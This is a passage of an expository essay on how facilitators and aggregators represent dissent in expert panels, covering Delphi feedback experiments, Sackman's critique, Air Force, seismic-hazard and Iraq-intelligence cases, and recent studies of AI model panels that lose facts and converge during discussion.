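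The percentile probably added little because panellists who know their own answer and the quartiles already know roughly where they stand. The fact gave them a reason to move in a particular direction. This is evidence that information about the question helps more than information about who thinks what. It isn't evidence that a more faithful summary of the panel improves its answers, because the fact came from the experimenters. In a real panel, such information often reaches the group through one member's comment, which a purely statistical summary leaves out. In the ibuprofen case, "two of three say yes" would barely help the other models, but the point about diuretics might change their answers.

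Scheibe and colleagues came to a similar view. They encouraged participants to write down their reasons, but the rounds went by so quickly that few did, and most of the feedback was charts. They warn that limited, "hard" feedback of this kind tends to force a consensus that may be irrational and short-lived.

A little feedback is enough to change people's answers. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports an experiment in which participants answered multiple-choice questions over several rounds and saw only a summary of the group's answers. The researchers gave participants an incentive to admit when they didn't know, which should have reduced blind guessing and copying. They were surprised to find that social influence was still substantial.

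The facilitator can also filter the feedback. According to the chapter by Scheibe and colleagues, Dalkey and Brown tried including only the answers that panellists were highly confident in. The results were slightly better at first, and clearly better in later work, provided that the confident group was reasonably large. Such a filter can make the final answer more correct but the feedback less faithful, because the panellists no longer see what the whole panel thinks. If the facilitator doesn't tell them about the filter, they may also mistake the confident group's view for the whole panel's. The facilitator can serve both correctness and faithfulness by reporting the confident answers and the whole panel's answers under separate labels.

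Even the standard statistics leave out a lot. In a panel of 20, the four people with the highest estimates could double them without changing the median or either quartile. OBrien reports a complaint from Sandow, another critic of Delphi, that "consensus" is an odd word for a range that covers only half of the respondents. OBrien also cites Derian and Morize, who found that people with consistent opinions clustered into subgroups, and thought that decision-makers would learn more from an analysis of the subgroups than from a single group opinion. A facilitator can therefore steer a panel without lying. For the bridge panel, the mean of 0.26 and the median of 0.10 are both true, but a panel that tends to move towards whatever figure it sees would presumably drift in different directions depending on which one it was shown.

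The number of other people whose answers a panellist sees also affects how likely they are to change their own. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) calls a change "virtuous" if it brings a person's opinion closer to the truth. It uses a simplified Delphi procedure with one participant at a time, who makes a forecast, sees information such as other people's forecasts, and can then revise it. This avoids having to assemble real groups and lets the experimenter control what each person sees. The experiments varied the size of the group and the diversity of its opinions. People were more likely to change their forecasts in the smallest and largest groups than in medium-sized ones, but group size had no effect on how much their forecasts improved.

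That result shows that a summary can make people more willing to revise their views without making the revisions any better. An aggregator that misstates how many panellists hold a view may therefore change how many readers revise their own, and there is no reason to expect the extra revisions to be in the right direction.

In *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, a review of the wider field, Wright and Rowe conclude that opinion changes are most likely to be appropriate when the group's members are varied and the minority opinion has some protection. Their conclusion is about accuracy rather than fairness. If the only person who knows the decisive fact is in the minority, a process that pressures her into agreeing will make the group more united but less accurate.

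### Sackman's critique

The strongest attack on Delphi came from within RAND, in Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a report for the US Air Force. Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and related works and found that the method failed to meet the standards that the American Psychological Association and other professional bodies had set for questionnaires and for experiments on people. He recommended that companies, institutions and governments stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established its principles.

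He argued that Delphi questions were often vague, that panellists gave snap judgements on complex issues, and that organisers had no consistent way of deciding who was an expert. In many cases, he said, experts' answers were indistinguishable from those of lay people. He also objected that reports presented this raw opinion as if it were systematic prediction.

His other main charge was against the facilitator. He wrote that Delphi's agreement was "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He asked whether the director of a study rewards conformity or dissent from one round to the next, whether publishing only the range between the quartiles is misleading, and whether reports should show the full spread of opinion in the first round. These questions are still worth asking about any aggregator.

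Sackman acknowledged that he had not systematically compared Delphi with rival techniques or tried to cover the whole literature on its applications. He described the unreliability of most Delphi results as "suggested, but not proven".

Delphi's defenders answered quickly. According to OBrien, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an entire issue to their replies in 1975. Olaf Helmer, who had helped to create the method, called Sackman's critique a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception. He accepted that many other criticisms of Delphi were justified and that the collection of expert judgement needed much more research. He also thought that experiments gave Delphi a slight advantage over other procedures. Twiss, another commentator, held that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support, but thought that people couldn't dismiss them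 entirely because RAND had published them, which is an argument from reputation rather than evidence.

OBrien's review mostly supports Sackman on experts. In one study, a panel of 26 experts and a panel of 25 housewives produced very similar forecasts about communications services in the home. In another, 192 engineering students gave much the same judgements about technology and American values as 58 senior scientists and science administrators had. Health planning was an exception, with experts producing plans of considerably higher quality. But many of these comparisons measured agreement between experts and lay people, not accuracy.

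The false-feedback experiments, including those that came after Sackman's report, show that a facilitator can manipulate a panel, but not that manipulation produces the agreement in ordinary Delphis. Honest feedback also draws people together, and Dalkey's students more often than not converged towards a better answer. Sackman was right that a reader can't tell from convergence alone whether a panel was manipulated, but his critics were entitled to ask for evidence that panels usually were.

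### Delphi against simple averaging

Experiments can test whether Delphi improves accuracy, and the fairest comparison is with a simple average. If averaging one round of answers were just as accurate, a facilitator would have little reason to run more rounds and risk misleading the panel.

By 1978 the evidence on Delphi was mixed. Among the studies in OBrien's review, one found that Delphi gave more accurate estimates than either a committee or an ordinary questionnaire. Another found that face-to-face groups did consistently better than Delphi, though the difference was not statistically significant. A third compared three ways for groups to solve a technical problem and found that Delphi produced the worst solutions. OBrien concluded that the method was still unproven after a quarter of a century.

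Two decades later, Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed a larger set of studies in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. In 12 studies, Delphi outperformed "statistical groups", whose members' separate answers the researchers simply combined. It did worse in two and tied in two. Delphi outperformed ordinary discussion groups in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperformed other structured procedures.

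If each decided comparison between Delphi and averaging were a fair coin toss, Delphi would win at least 12 of the 14 less than 1 percent of the time. The evidence that Delphi beats discussion groups is weaker, since it would win at least five of six comparisons by chance about 11 percent of the time. Neither calculation accounts for the size of the studies, the size of the wins, or the possibility that researchers left disappointing results unpublished. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published alongside the review, adds that there were few validation studies and that they often left out important details about their methods.

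The tally is still the best reply to Sackman on accuracy, because it counts Delphi's results against those of a method without feedback. It is less useful for explaining why Delphi wins, because a "Delphi" might include written reasons or only a median, and might run for two rounds or five. *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques* (1996) had already identified shortcomings in this kind of validation research and called for a new direction. The experiments by Dalkey, Brown and Cochran and by Bolger and colleagues are more useful here, since they varied one part of the procedure and kept the rest the same.

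There are also hints that most of the benefit comes early. *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* compared four ways for existing work teams to forecast sales. All four beat the average of the members' own forecasts, which were biased. The largest improvements came from the first round of Delphi and from picking the member whose forecast the group judged most accurate, which is roughly what a judge does in a panel of models. OBrien cites other researchers who found that rounds after the first narrowed the spread but added little other useful information. Brockhoff's bankers fit the same pattern, since they had usually reached their best results by the third round.

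Each extra round adds another summary from the facilitator that could mislead the panel. If accuracy improves mostly in the early rounds, later rounds mainly increase agreement while exposing the panel to more of the facilitator's mistakes. A third or fourth round is easier to justify when someone has a new argument or fact to share.

### From human panels to models

The false-feedback experiments measured how people reacted to mistakes that the experimenter had chosen. Estimating the harm that aggregators do also requires knowing how often a facilitator or synthesiser makes such mistakes unprompted. The false-feedback experiments can't show this because their mistakes were deliberate. The experiments with honest feedback can't show it either, because the facilitator only had to calculate medians and quartiles, which left little room to misread anybody.

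The human results apply most directly to systems in which a synthesiser summarises the panel between rounds, since it then does the facilitator's job. Models may yield to a reported majority more or less readily than Air Force officers did, and only experiments on models can settle that. If a panel of models answers just once, only the user reads the summary. A user like the woman with the sore back reads it to get an answer and, unlike a Delphi panellist, has none of her own to compare it with. Tolon's mathematicians had their own estimates, and most of them still moved when shown the false figure.

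The design of the Air Force experiment is easier to apply to AI models than its results. An investigator could give one set of models a false summary on half of the questions, give a matching set a false summary on the other half, and compare the answers question by question. With models, it would also be easy to vary the type of mistake, for example by dropping a reason in one run and misstating a count in the next. Human experimenters mostly falsified statistics, so their results are weak evidence of what happens when a summary reports the numbers correctly but omits the reason behind a minority's answer.

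Systems with several rounds also need to keep the first-round answers, because a synthesiser's mistake can change the models' answers in later rounds. Suppose the synthesiser wrongly tells the ibuprofen panel that all three models answered that the drug is safe for this woman, and the third model then drops its warning about diuretics. A final report of unanimity would match the second round, and an auditor would find the warning only in the first.

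## What happened to dissent in the reports of real expert panels

Experimenters deliberately gave false summaries to the Air Force officers and Tolon's mathematicians. The records of working panels show what report writers did with dissent outside experiments. Three US government cases have left unusually good records, and each shows a different problem. In an Air Force ranking exercise, a single result would probably have hidden a split between organisations. In two studies of earthquake hazard, one expert's view counted for too much. The secret 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq recorded who dissented and why, but the public document left this out.

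### A split between organisations

In the early 1970s the US Air Force kept an official list of systems it might one day build, so that its laboratories would know which technologies to work on. The list called for more work than the laboratories could do, so somebody had to set priorities. In a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's book, Chester Jones describes how 61 senior managers and technical staff ranked thirty of these systems. The organisers ran a separate three-round Delphi in each of four organisations: a planning office and the laboratories for avionics, engines and flight dynamics.

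Jones reports the answers to three questions. Each expert ranked all thirty systems by how much the laboratories' current programmes would help them succeed, then by how important they would be to national defence if they worked, and then by how much the laboratories could contribute to defence through them.

All four panels converged to about the same degree on the first question. The planners converged least on importance to defence, although this was the question they were best qualified to answer. Jones points out that in a merged panel the laboratories' stronger convergence could have masked the planners' disagreement and given "a false sense of expert agreement".

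The planners also disagreed with the laboratories about whether the laboratories were doing the right work. Jones measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the rankings by current help and by importance to defence was 0.30 for the planners and between 0.45 and 0.79 for the three laboratories. The correlation between current help and where the laboratories could contribute most was 0.32 for the planners and at least 0.70 for every laboratory. The planners therefore wanted a much bigger change in the laboratories' direction than the laboratories did. They also attached more importance to advanced systems in the distant future. Jones suggests that the planners may have seen the benefits more clearly, while the laboratories may have better understood the difficulties.

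A merged panel could have hidden all this without anyone changing their mind. If 14 of the 61 experts were planners who all ranked a system 5th, and the other 47 all ranked it 20th, the median and both quartiles would be 20. The usual Delphi statistics would show perfect agreement, even though nearly a quarter of the panel thought the system was one of the most important on the list.

The disagreements look like honest differences of judgement rather than laboratories promoting their own projects, which makes them more useful to whoever sets the budget. Jones checked for self-promotion by comparing how the four panels ranked the systems that depended most on each laboratory's work. One laboratory gave the systems that depended on it an average rank of 22.3 out of 30, worse than any other panel did (15.1 to 20.0). Another gave those that depended on it an average of 12.0, in the middle of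 the other panels' averages. The third ranked those that depended on it slightly better than the other panels did, at 14.9 against 15.6 to 15.9.

Jones never ran the merged panel, so we can only infer what it would have hidden, though the inference is reasonable. The organisations averaged about fifteen experts each, so some of the differences between panels could also be due to chance.

A report can also keep such a split visible within a single panel. Another chapter of the same book reports a Delphi on drug-abuse policy in which Irene Anne Jillson compared the votes of self-rated policy experts with those of the other respondents. All of the self-rated experts wanted Congress to ban alcohol and tobacco advertising, compared with 58 percent of the others. A single percentage for the whole panel would have hidden this difference, which takes one extra column to show.

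### One expert who moved the average

In the 1980s, two teams estimated how likely strong earthquake shaking was at sites in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains, and their results mattered for nuclear power plants. One team worked for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the other for the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body funded by electricity companies. Both relied on experts because the evidence about eastern earthquakes was limited and scientists could legitimately interpret it in very different ways.

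For most sites, the two studies' mean estimates differed significantly, but their medians were much closer. This happened because every expert had equal weight, which allowed one outlier to move the mean. Nobody fully understood this at the time, and the gap between the means caused alarm and several attempts to explain it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute then sponsored a seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, known as SSHAC, to write guidelines. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, concluded that studies of this kind disagreed mainly because of their procedures, not their earth science. Much of the trouble, in their view, came from confusion about what an expert on a panel is supposed to be doing. They separated three roles:

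- A proponent argues for a particular technical position.
- An evaluator weighs all the positions in the field, whoever holds them.
- An integrator works out the range of views that the evidence can support, and how much weight each deserves.

One integrator can handle most questions without a formal panel, but for the hardest ones SSHAC recommends a panel run by a "technical facilitator/integrator", who may be one person or a small team. The experts first exchange information and challenge one another. Each then acts as an evaluator, and afterwards as an integrator who advises on the views of the whole technical community. The facilitator combines this advice into a result that the panel can endorse, both technically and as a fair outcome of the process. The experts can still disagree with one another, as long as they accept that the result represents the disagreement fairly.

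Equal weights are still the simplest way to combine the experts' answers, and the facilitator tries to structure the discussion so that equal weights will be appropriate. But if an outlying interpretation remains after the discussion, the facilitator may give it less weight. In their foreword, the sponsors prefer this to rigid equal weighting, which can let one outlier dominate the final hazard estimate.

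This gives the facilitator a lot of power. For example, five experts might estimate the yearly chance of a certain level of shaking, with four saying 1 in 100,000 and one saying 1 in 1,000. With equal weights, the mean is about 1 in 4,800. If the facilitator cuts the outlier's weight from 20 percent to 2 percent, the mean falls to about 1 in 34,000. That decision alone reduces the estimated risk by a factor of seven, about as much as any geological discovery might change it.

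Budnitz and colleagues insist that the facilitator isn't a "super-expert" with the final say on whose view is best, and they recommend independent peer review as one safeguard. Late-stage reviewers examine a study when it is almost finished, while participatory reviewers follow it as it happens and can object to the facilitator's treatment of an expert in time to change it. The committee strongly recommends participatory review for complex questions, especially review of the process, because procedural mistakes can be harder to find afterwards than technical ones. A late reviewer who receives only a table of final weights can check the arithmetic, but can't tell whether an outlying expert got a proper hearing.

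A faithful report, in the sense used so far, represents the panel, but SSHAC wants the result to represent the whole informed technical community, with the panel as a guide to it. If one of five panellists holds a view that only 2 percent of specialists share, a weight of 20 percent overstates the view's support in the field, while a weight of 2 percent understates its support on the panel. The facilitator can avoid misleading readers about either by publishing each expert's answer next to the weighted result and giving the reason for the weights.

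Cutting an outlier's weight is still risky, since unpopular views are sometimes right. Nobody will know soon whether the outlier was right, because it takes a very long time to observe whether an event happens once in 5,000 years or once in 34,000. Until then, people can judge such a report by how it treats the experts.

The full process is expensive. A panel that reviewed the guidelines for the National Academies expected organisations to use it almost exclusively for major critical facilities. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes four levels of study, of increasing cost and complexity. Budnitz and colleagues chose not to search in detail for errors in the two earlier studies. Their guidelines rest on wide experience of such projects, but not on an experiment in which the same experts went through both the old process and the new one.

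### Dissent without its holders

According to The New York Times, US intelligence agencies learned in early 2001 that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong. The tubes might have been for ordinary artillery rockets or for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons.

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a classified National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Such an estimate is supposed to give the agencies' combined judgement and record any disagreements among them. A few days later, on 4 October, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) released a 28-page public version, known as the White Paper. The two documents drew on largely the same experts and evidence, so comparing them shows what happened to the dissent.

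The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) includes such a comparison.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public White Paper | Type of misstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the aluminium tubes | Most agencies think centrifuges. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagree, by name | Most specialists think centrifuges, but "some" think conventional weapons | Holders and reasons removed |
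| Purpose of Iraq's small drones | Probably to deliver biological weapons. Air Force intelligence disagrees, by name | No account of the Air Force's view | Omission |
| Size of the chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, with an admission that the agencies have little specific information | Probably a few hundred tonnes, without the admission | Uncertainty removed |

The public paper reported that people disagreed about the tubes and roughly what they thought. That makes it more faithful than the ibuprofen summary, which dropped the objection about diuretics altogether. But it attributed the dissent to "some", which could mean a few junior analysts. The dissenters were two whole organisations, and one of them, the Energy Department, had the government's leading experts on centrifuges. A reader who knew that might well have given the minority view more weight than the majority's.

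The White Paper also left out the reasons for the dissent. The State Department's bureau had pointed to the very large number of tubes, the way the Iraqis tested them, and how little they did to keep the purchases secret. Readers could have assessed those arguments. Without them, they could only go by how many agencies took each side, and the White Paper didn't give those numbers.

The two dissenting agencies also disagreed with each other. The State Department's bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department thought Iraq was restarting one, but it rejected the majority's main piece of evidence and relied on other evidence. Counting conclusions therefore puts the Energy Department in the majority and hides its dispute about the evidence. The same problem arises in List and Pettit's courtroom, where the number of votes for a verdict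 hides a dispute about the grounds.

The need to protect secret sources is a fair reason for some of the White Paper's cuts, but a weak one for removing the names of the dissenting agencies. The government left those names in when it declassified the estimate's main conclusions in July 2003.

According to a news report that Global Policy Forum reposted, the Senate committee found that the CIA's public paper also presented estimates as facts and exaggerated Iraq's ability to strike the United States.

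#### Losses inside the classified estimate

Some of the detail had disappeared before anyone wrote the White Paper. The classified estimate opened with a short list of "key judgments", followed by a long text. An analyst from the State Department's bureau told the Senate committee that the agencies had failed to make the key judgments match the text, which particularly worried him because many readers stop after the key judgments. A CIA biological weapons analyst gave the example of the flat statement that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. She thought "we assess that" would have been more accurate because it would have reflected the qualifications in the longer text.

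The estimate's footnotes also understated how many people doubted its judgement about the drones. The Air Force disagreed in a footnote. An analyst at the State Department's bureau also disagreed but didn't join the footnote. When the committee's staff asked him why, he called it "probably an example of the speed of the process". One Energy Department analyst said that a process which normally takes four to six months had gone ahead without much of the usual scientific debate.

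On the tubes, however, an Energy Department analyst was satisfied with the estimate. He told the committee that his department had got its position into it and that the result "turned out fair in the end". His opinion is good evidence because he belonged to the minority and knew what it had wanted to say. It also fits the idea that an aggregator makes fewer mistakes about dissenters when they can check the draft, since the agencies negotiated the classified text and the dissenters made sure their own passages were accurate.

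Even so, the estimate was wrong about the tubes. The Senate committee concluded that the information available at the time pointed to conventional rockets. The classified text described the panel's views mostly faithfully, but the majority was mistaken. Presenting the dissent more carefully would have helped readers doubt the majority, but it wouldn't have changed the majority's mind. Most of the analysts who complained about the rush said that extra time would have improved the wording but left the basic conclusions the same, and the committee agreed that haste hadn't caused the fundamental errors.

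#### How dissent faded in other papers

The committee found a similar problem in a CIA paper from June 2002 about Iraq's links to al-Qaida. Two CIA offices worked on the paper: the Counterterrorism Center, which looked aggressively for connections, and the office responsible for the Near East, which wanted several sources before making a claim. After eight months of drafts, the Counterterrorism Center produced a version without the other office's agreement, and the agency published it. A note at the front described the approach as "purposefully aggressive" and summarized the objections of "some analysts", who believed there had been only occasional, wary contacts.

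The Near East office thought the note didn't adequately describe how the two offices differed. Four days after publication, the CIA's ombudsman received a confidential complaint that the paper was misleading because it didn't make clear that the office had never agreed to it. As with the tubes, "some analysts" meant an entire organisation, here one of only two that had worked on the paper.

Dissent can also disappear when later writers reuse an earlier report. The State Department's bureau doubted reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa. Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that some later reports left out this dissent, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration to the United Nations.

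### What published Delphi studies leave out

Few expert panels undergo a Senate investigation, so researchers studying how most panels handle disagreement have to rely on what the panels publish, which is often too little. Niederberger and Spranger (2020), in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, reviewed twelve systematic reviews of Delphi studies in health and found that researchers had modified the method in many ways.

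The most detailed figures come from *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025), which examined 287 studies that sought consensus on subjects such as treatment guidelines, research priorities and medical training. All appeared between 2018 and April 2021, after a reporting checklist for Delphi studies in palliative care became available.

Their most relevant finding is that the researchers in 178 of the 287 studies, or 62 percent, didn't report how they had analysed written answers. Excluding the 26 studies where the question didn't apply, the share is about 68 percent of 261.

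Someone in each of those studies had to decide which comments meant the same thing, which to send back to the panel, and which to leave out. In Jillson's drug-policy Delphi, which is more open than most, respondents suggested 46 additional issues, and her team turned them into 16 statements for the panel to vote on. The team may have merged duplicates or lost some unusual ideas, and the two numbers alone don't show which. Readers of most of the 178 studies know even less about what happened to the comments.

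A team can analyse comments carefully and leave the description out to save space, so missing information doesn't prove a mistake. Readers can't check this part of the facilitator's work in 62 percent of the studies, but the share in which the facilitator misrepresented somebody could be far lower.

However, the sample probably makes the field look better than it is. Schifano and Niederberger excluded 194 papers because they couldn't tell whether these were really Delphi studies or how the researchers had defined consensus. The remaining 287 were better documented.

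The word "consensus" can hide a sizeable minority. Most of the studies defined it by a percentage of agreement, with a median threshold of 75 percent and a range of 40 to 100. The median final panel had 26 members. On a panel of that size with a 75 percent threshold, six people can reject a statement and it still counts as consensus. This does no harm if the report gives the vote, but a guideline that reprints only the approved statements makes a vote of 20 to 6 look unanimous. Researchers who choose the threshold after seeing the answers can also pick one that produces consensus. Only 36 percent of the studies reported setting it in advance, while 61 percent left the timing unclear.

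These studies are also vulnerable to a problem Linstone and Turoff warned about, that dissenters drop out. Among the studies whose panels didn't grow, the final panel was on average 19 percent smaller than the first, and Schifano and Niederberger quote Gargon and colleagues, who suspect that people with minority opinions may be among those who leave. For example, with the median panel sizes of 31 in the first round and 26 in the last, a statement might start with 21 supporters, or 68 percent, which is too few for consensus. If five of the ten opponents then drop out, the same 21 supporters make up 81 percent of the final panel, which counts as consensus although nobody has changed their mind.

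Researchers could test for this by comparing the first-round answers of people who left and people who stayed. The studies in the review mostly didn't discuss why people had left, so nobody knows how much of their consensus arose this way. Many invited only people who had completed the previous round, which made the problem harder to fix. In an experiment by Boel and colleagues, also described in the review, the response rate was 61 percent when the organisers invited everyone to every round and 46 percent when they invited only those who had responded before.

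Splits between groups, like those Jones found, are also hard to see in this literature. About two-thirds of the panels mixed people from different professions or fields, and another quarter also included patients or others with personal experience of the condition. Yet only 6 percent of the studies gave panellists feedback broken down by group. Brookes and colleagues found that such feedback brought the groups closer together, but MacLennan and colleagues couldn't confirm this in a randomised study. Whatever the effect on panellists, a breakdown by group in the final report would let readers see whether the patients had agreed with the doctors.

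### Why the known cases are a selected sample

The Senate committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people and received over 30,000 pages of documents on top of the 15,000 or so they started with. The WMD Commission, which the president set up to examine the same failure, interviewed hundreds of officials. Governments don't put that much effort into investigating a panel whose advice worked. If report writers misstated dissent in a fifth of all reports, whether or not things went well afterwards, investigators who studied only the disasters would keep finding ignored dissenters, and might conclude that ignoring them had caused the disasters.

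Hindsight adds to this, because once everyone knows that the tubes were for rockets, the Energy Department's objection looks like the most important passage in the estimate. The same file must have contained other objections that turned out to be wrong, and nobody has a reason to complain about how those were treated. The Senate committee's staff tried to limit the effect of hindsight by finishing their analysis of the prewar material before considering what inspectors had found after the invasion.

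Jones's exercise is also a selected case, although it wasn't a failure. If all four organisations had given the same answers, there would have been little reason to write a chapter about it.

These records also don't usually show what a different writer would have done with the same experts. The two earthquake studies come fairly close because two teams examined the same region, but the teams used different experts as well as different procedures. The classified estimate and the White Paper make a better comparison because the views behind them were nearly the same. Comparing them shows what the public version left out, but not how much the omissions mattered. Members of Congress, unlike the public, could read the classified version, but the two audiences differed in so many other ways that nobody can tell what the public would have thought if the White Paper had named the Energy Department.

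## Experiments on models that see each other's answers

When models read one another's answers and revise their own, dissent can disappear before the aggregator runs. Suppose a panel's first answers contain ten minority points. The models drop six during discussion, and the aggregator then omits one of the remaining four. An auditor who compares the final report with the first answers will find seven points missing and may blame the aggregator for all of them. If the auditor compares the report only with the last round, they will find one missing and may conclude that the system loses very little.

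### How facts disappear during discussion

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured such losses with a method they call DelibTrace. They used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit on which readers had disagreed and 1,044 news stories likely to cause controversy, each with a yes-or-no question. In one dilemma, a woman who has repeatedly reminded her boyfriend to renew his passport before their holiday plans to say nothing more and, if necessary, go alone. The question is whether she is wrong.

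The method works like this:

1. GPT-5 splits the background into atomic facts, which are short statements that each make one checkable claim and can be understood alone. After merging overlaps, it keeps about 12 per dilemma and 16 per news story.
2. GPT-5 marks a fact as critical if it could influence the answer to the question. About eight facts per case qualify.
3. GPT-5 sorts the facts into four overlapping sets, each meant to resemble what one person might know. No set contains every fact, but together they cover them all.
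4. Each panellist receives one set and an assigned answer, yes or no, and writes an opening post that should mention all its facts.
5. For three rounds, the panellists read other panellists' posts and rewrite their own. In the fully connected version everyone reads everyone else, while in the other versions (a chain and a tree) they read only their neighbours.
6. After each round, GPT-5 checks which of the original facts each post still expresses and which answer it supports.

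Wan and colleagues measure retention with the Jaccard index, the number of facts that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. For the panel as a whole, this is simply the share of the original facts that at least one panellist still mentions. It started at or very near 1 for every model. After three fully connected rounds, retention of the critical facts had fallen to these levels:

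| Model | Moral dilemmas | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.465 | 0.322 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.767 | 0.648 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.783 | 0.715 |

The panellists lost these facts even though they were instructed to keep as many as possible. When GPT-4.1 panellists revised their posts three times without seeing anyone else's, they lost 19.2 percentage points of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 67.8 points in the full discussion. Most of the loss therefore came from contact with the other panellists.

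Two features of the set-up probably made it worse. Each panellist had to fit its view into one paragraph, so replying to others left less room for facts. After the opening post, each panellist's prompt contained only its previous post and the others' posts, not its original facts, so no panellist could bring back a fact that had dropped out of every post. Wan and colleagues suggest a shared ledger of evidence as a remedy, but they didn't test one.

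GPT-4.1's brevity may also explain why it lost the most. When the researchers asked the three models to describe 100 news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 averaged 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

The same paper reports much larger losses for individual panellists, whose retention of critical facts fell by 60 to 85 points. Those figures exaggerate the forgetting, because learning facts from other panellists lowers a panellist's score. A panellist that starts with five facts, keeps them all and picks up five more scores only 0.5, because the index divides by all ten. The figures for the whole panel don't have this problem.

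People also disagree about which facts are critical. Three annotators each picked the critical fact from pairs of facts. They matched GPT-5's label 76.7 percent of the time, when guessing would match half the time. Their agreement with one another was 0.541, compared with 0.947 when they identified which answer a post supported. The main finding doesn't depend on the label. GPT-4.1's panels ended with even lower retention when all facts were counted, 0.329 on the dilemmas and 0.204 on the news.

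Some of these losses are harmless, since any useful discussion has to compress. But the surviving facts were more general than the lost ones, scoring 2.73 against 2.33 on a five-point scale of abstractness. In the ibuprofen case, "ask a doctor if you have concerns" would be more likely to survive than the point about diuretics. GPT-5 judged that the facts still present anywhere in the panel after three rounds would seriously mislead a reader in 64.5 percent of the dilemmas and 58.4 percent of the news stories.

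A panel of GPT, Gemini and Qwen models retained 0.598 of the critical facts in the news stories, while a panel of three GPT versions retained 0.357. Most of this advantage may come from including Gemini and Qwen rather than from mixing models from different companies, because the three single-model panels in the table average 0.56 on news.

### How positions converge

Wan and colleagues measure the spread of opinion with stance entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of panellists who support each answer. With eight panellists, an even split between two answers gives 0.69, six against two gives 0.56, and unanimity gives 0. In the GPT-4.1 panels, stance entropy fell steadily from round to round.

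Entropy can't show whether a panel converged because of a good argument. In 59 to 76 percent of cases, the final majority matched the answer the same model gave when the researchers asked it directly, with no discussion, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This suggests that the convergence often wasn't due to a good argument. Some of it may be specific to the experiment, since the researchers assigned the opening positions. A model that drops an assigned position may be abandoning a role and returning to the answer it would have given anyway.

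Telling panellists to stick to their original view preserved their disagreement but hardly changed how many facts they lost. An aggregator could therefore report the disagreement accurately but be unable to explain it, because the reasons for it had been lost.

Dissent can also turn into compromise. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four models discussed problems for four rounds. One task was to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon, and one member, the expert, had NASA's reasoning about every item. In one discussion, another member proposed moving a portable heater up to seventh place. The expert explained that the team would be on the sunlit side of the moon, in spacesuits that control temperature. A third member acknowledged the argument but proposed eighth place.

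The teams' rankings had 79 percent more error than the expert's own. Telling the teams who the expert was didn't reduce the gap, which was then 82 percent. The gap was larger when non-experts proposed more compromises and smaller when they deferred more. Earlier research cited by Pappu and colleagues found that human teams reliably match their expert once they know who it is. Compromising does have a benefit, because a saboteur on the team also had little effect.

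These moon-survival teams used small, older models, but teams of stronger models also fell short on standard benchmarks, by 8.1 to 37.6 percent. That shortfall was measured against the questions that at least one member had answered correctly, so to avoid it a team would have had to know whom to believe on every question. Each team's final answer came from one randomly chosen member, so some of the loss may have occurred at that step and not in the discussion.

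### How much of the change other models cause

A model may change its answer just because someone asks it again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated this effect from the panel's influence. They gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o and focused on the 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, for a total of 5,200 answers. Each copy then answered again under three separate conditions, starting from its first answer each time.

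| What the copy saw before answering again | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Only its own first answer | 37.0% |
| The other copies' answers | 46.9% |
| The other copies' answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

Most of the changes in the second condition would probably have happened anyway, but without the first condition, an investigator might have attributed all of them to the panel. The panel's influence is clearer among the answers that stayed the same when a copy reconsidered alone. For 29.3 percent of these, the copy switched to another copy's answer once it was visible. Of those 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Dissent therefore sometimes disappears in discussion because a copy has corrected a mistake.

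How often a model changes its answer without any outside influence varies so much that an auditor has to measure it for each system. On the same benchmark, the rate was 12 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74 percent for Qwen3-Plus. The rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. On a different set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 percent of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7 percent when told to reconsider.

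Discussion also did not make the panel's majority vote more accurate. The vote was right on 77.35 percent of all questions both when the copies reconsidered alone and when they read one another's full reasoning, although discussion used 57 percent more tokens (the units of text that models process). Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

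*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports much better results from debate on logic puzzles about who is lying. The share of the easiest puzzles that the panel solved completely rose from 17 to 69 percent. However, during the debate the models considered the puzzle's characters one at a time, and a supervisor model could break ties. The study had no condition in which the models did the same work alone, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the exchange between them.

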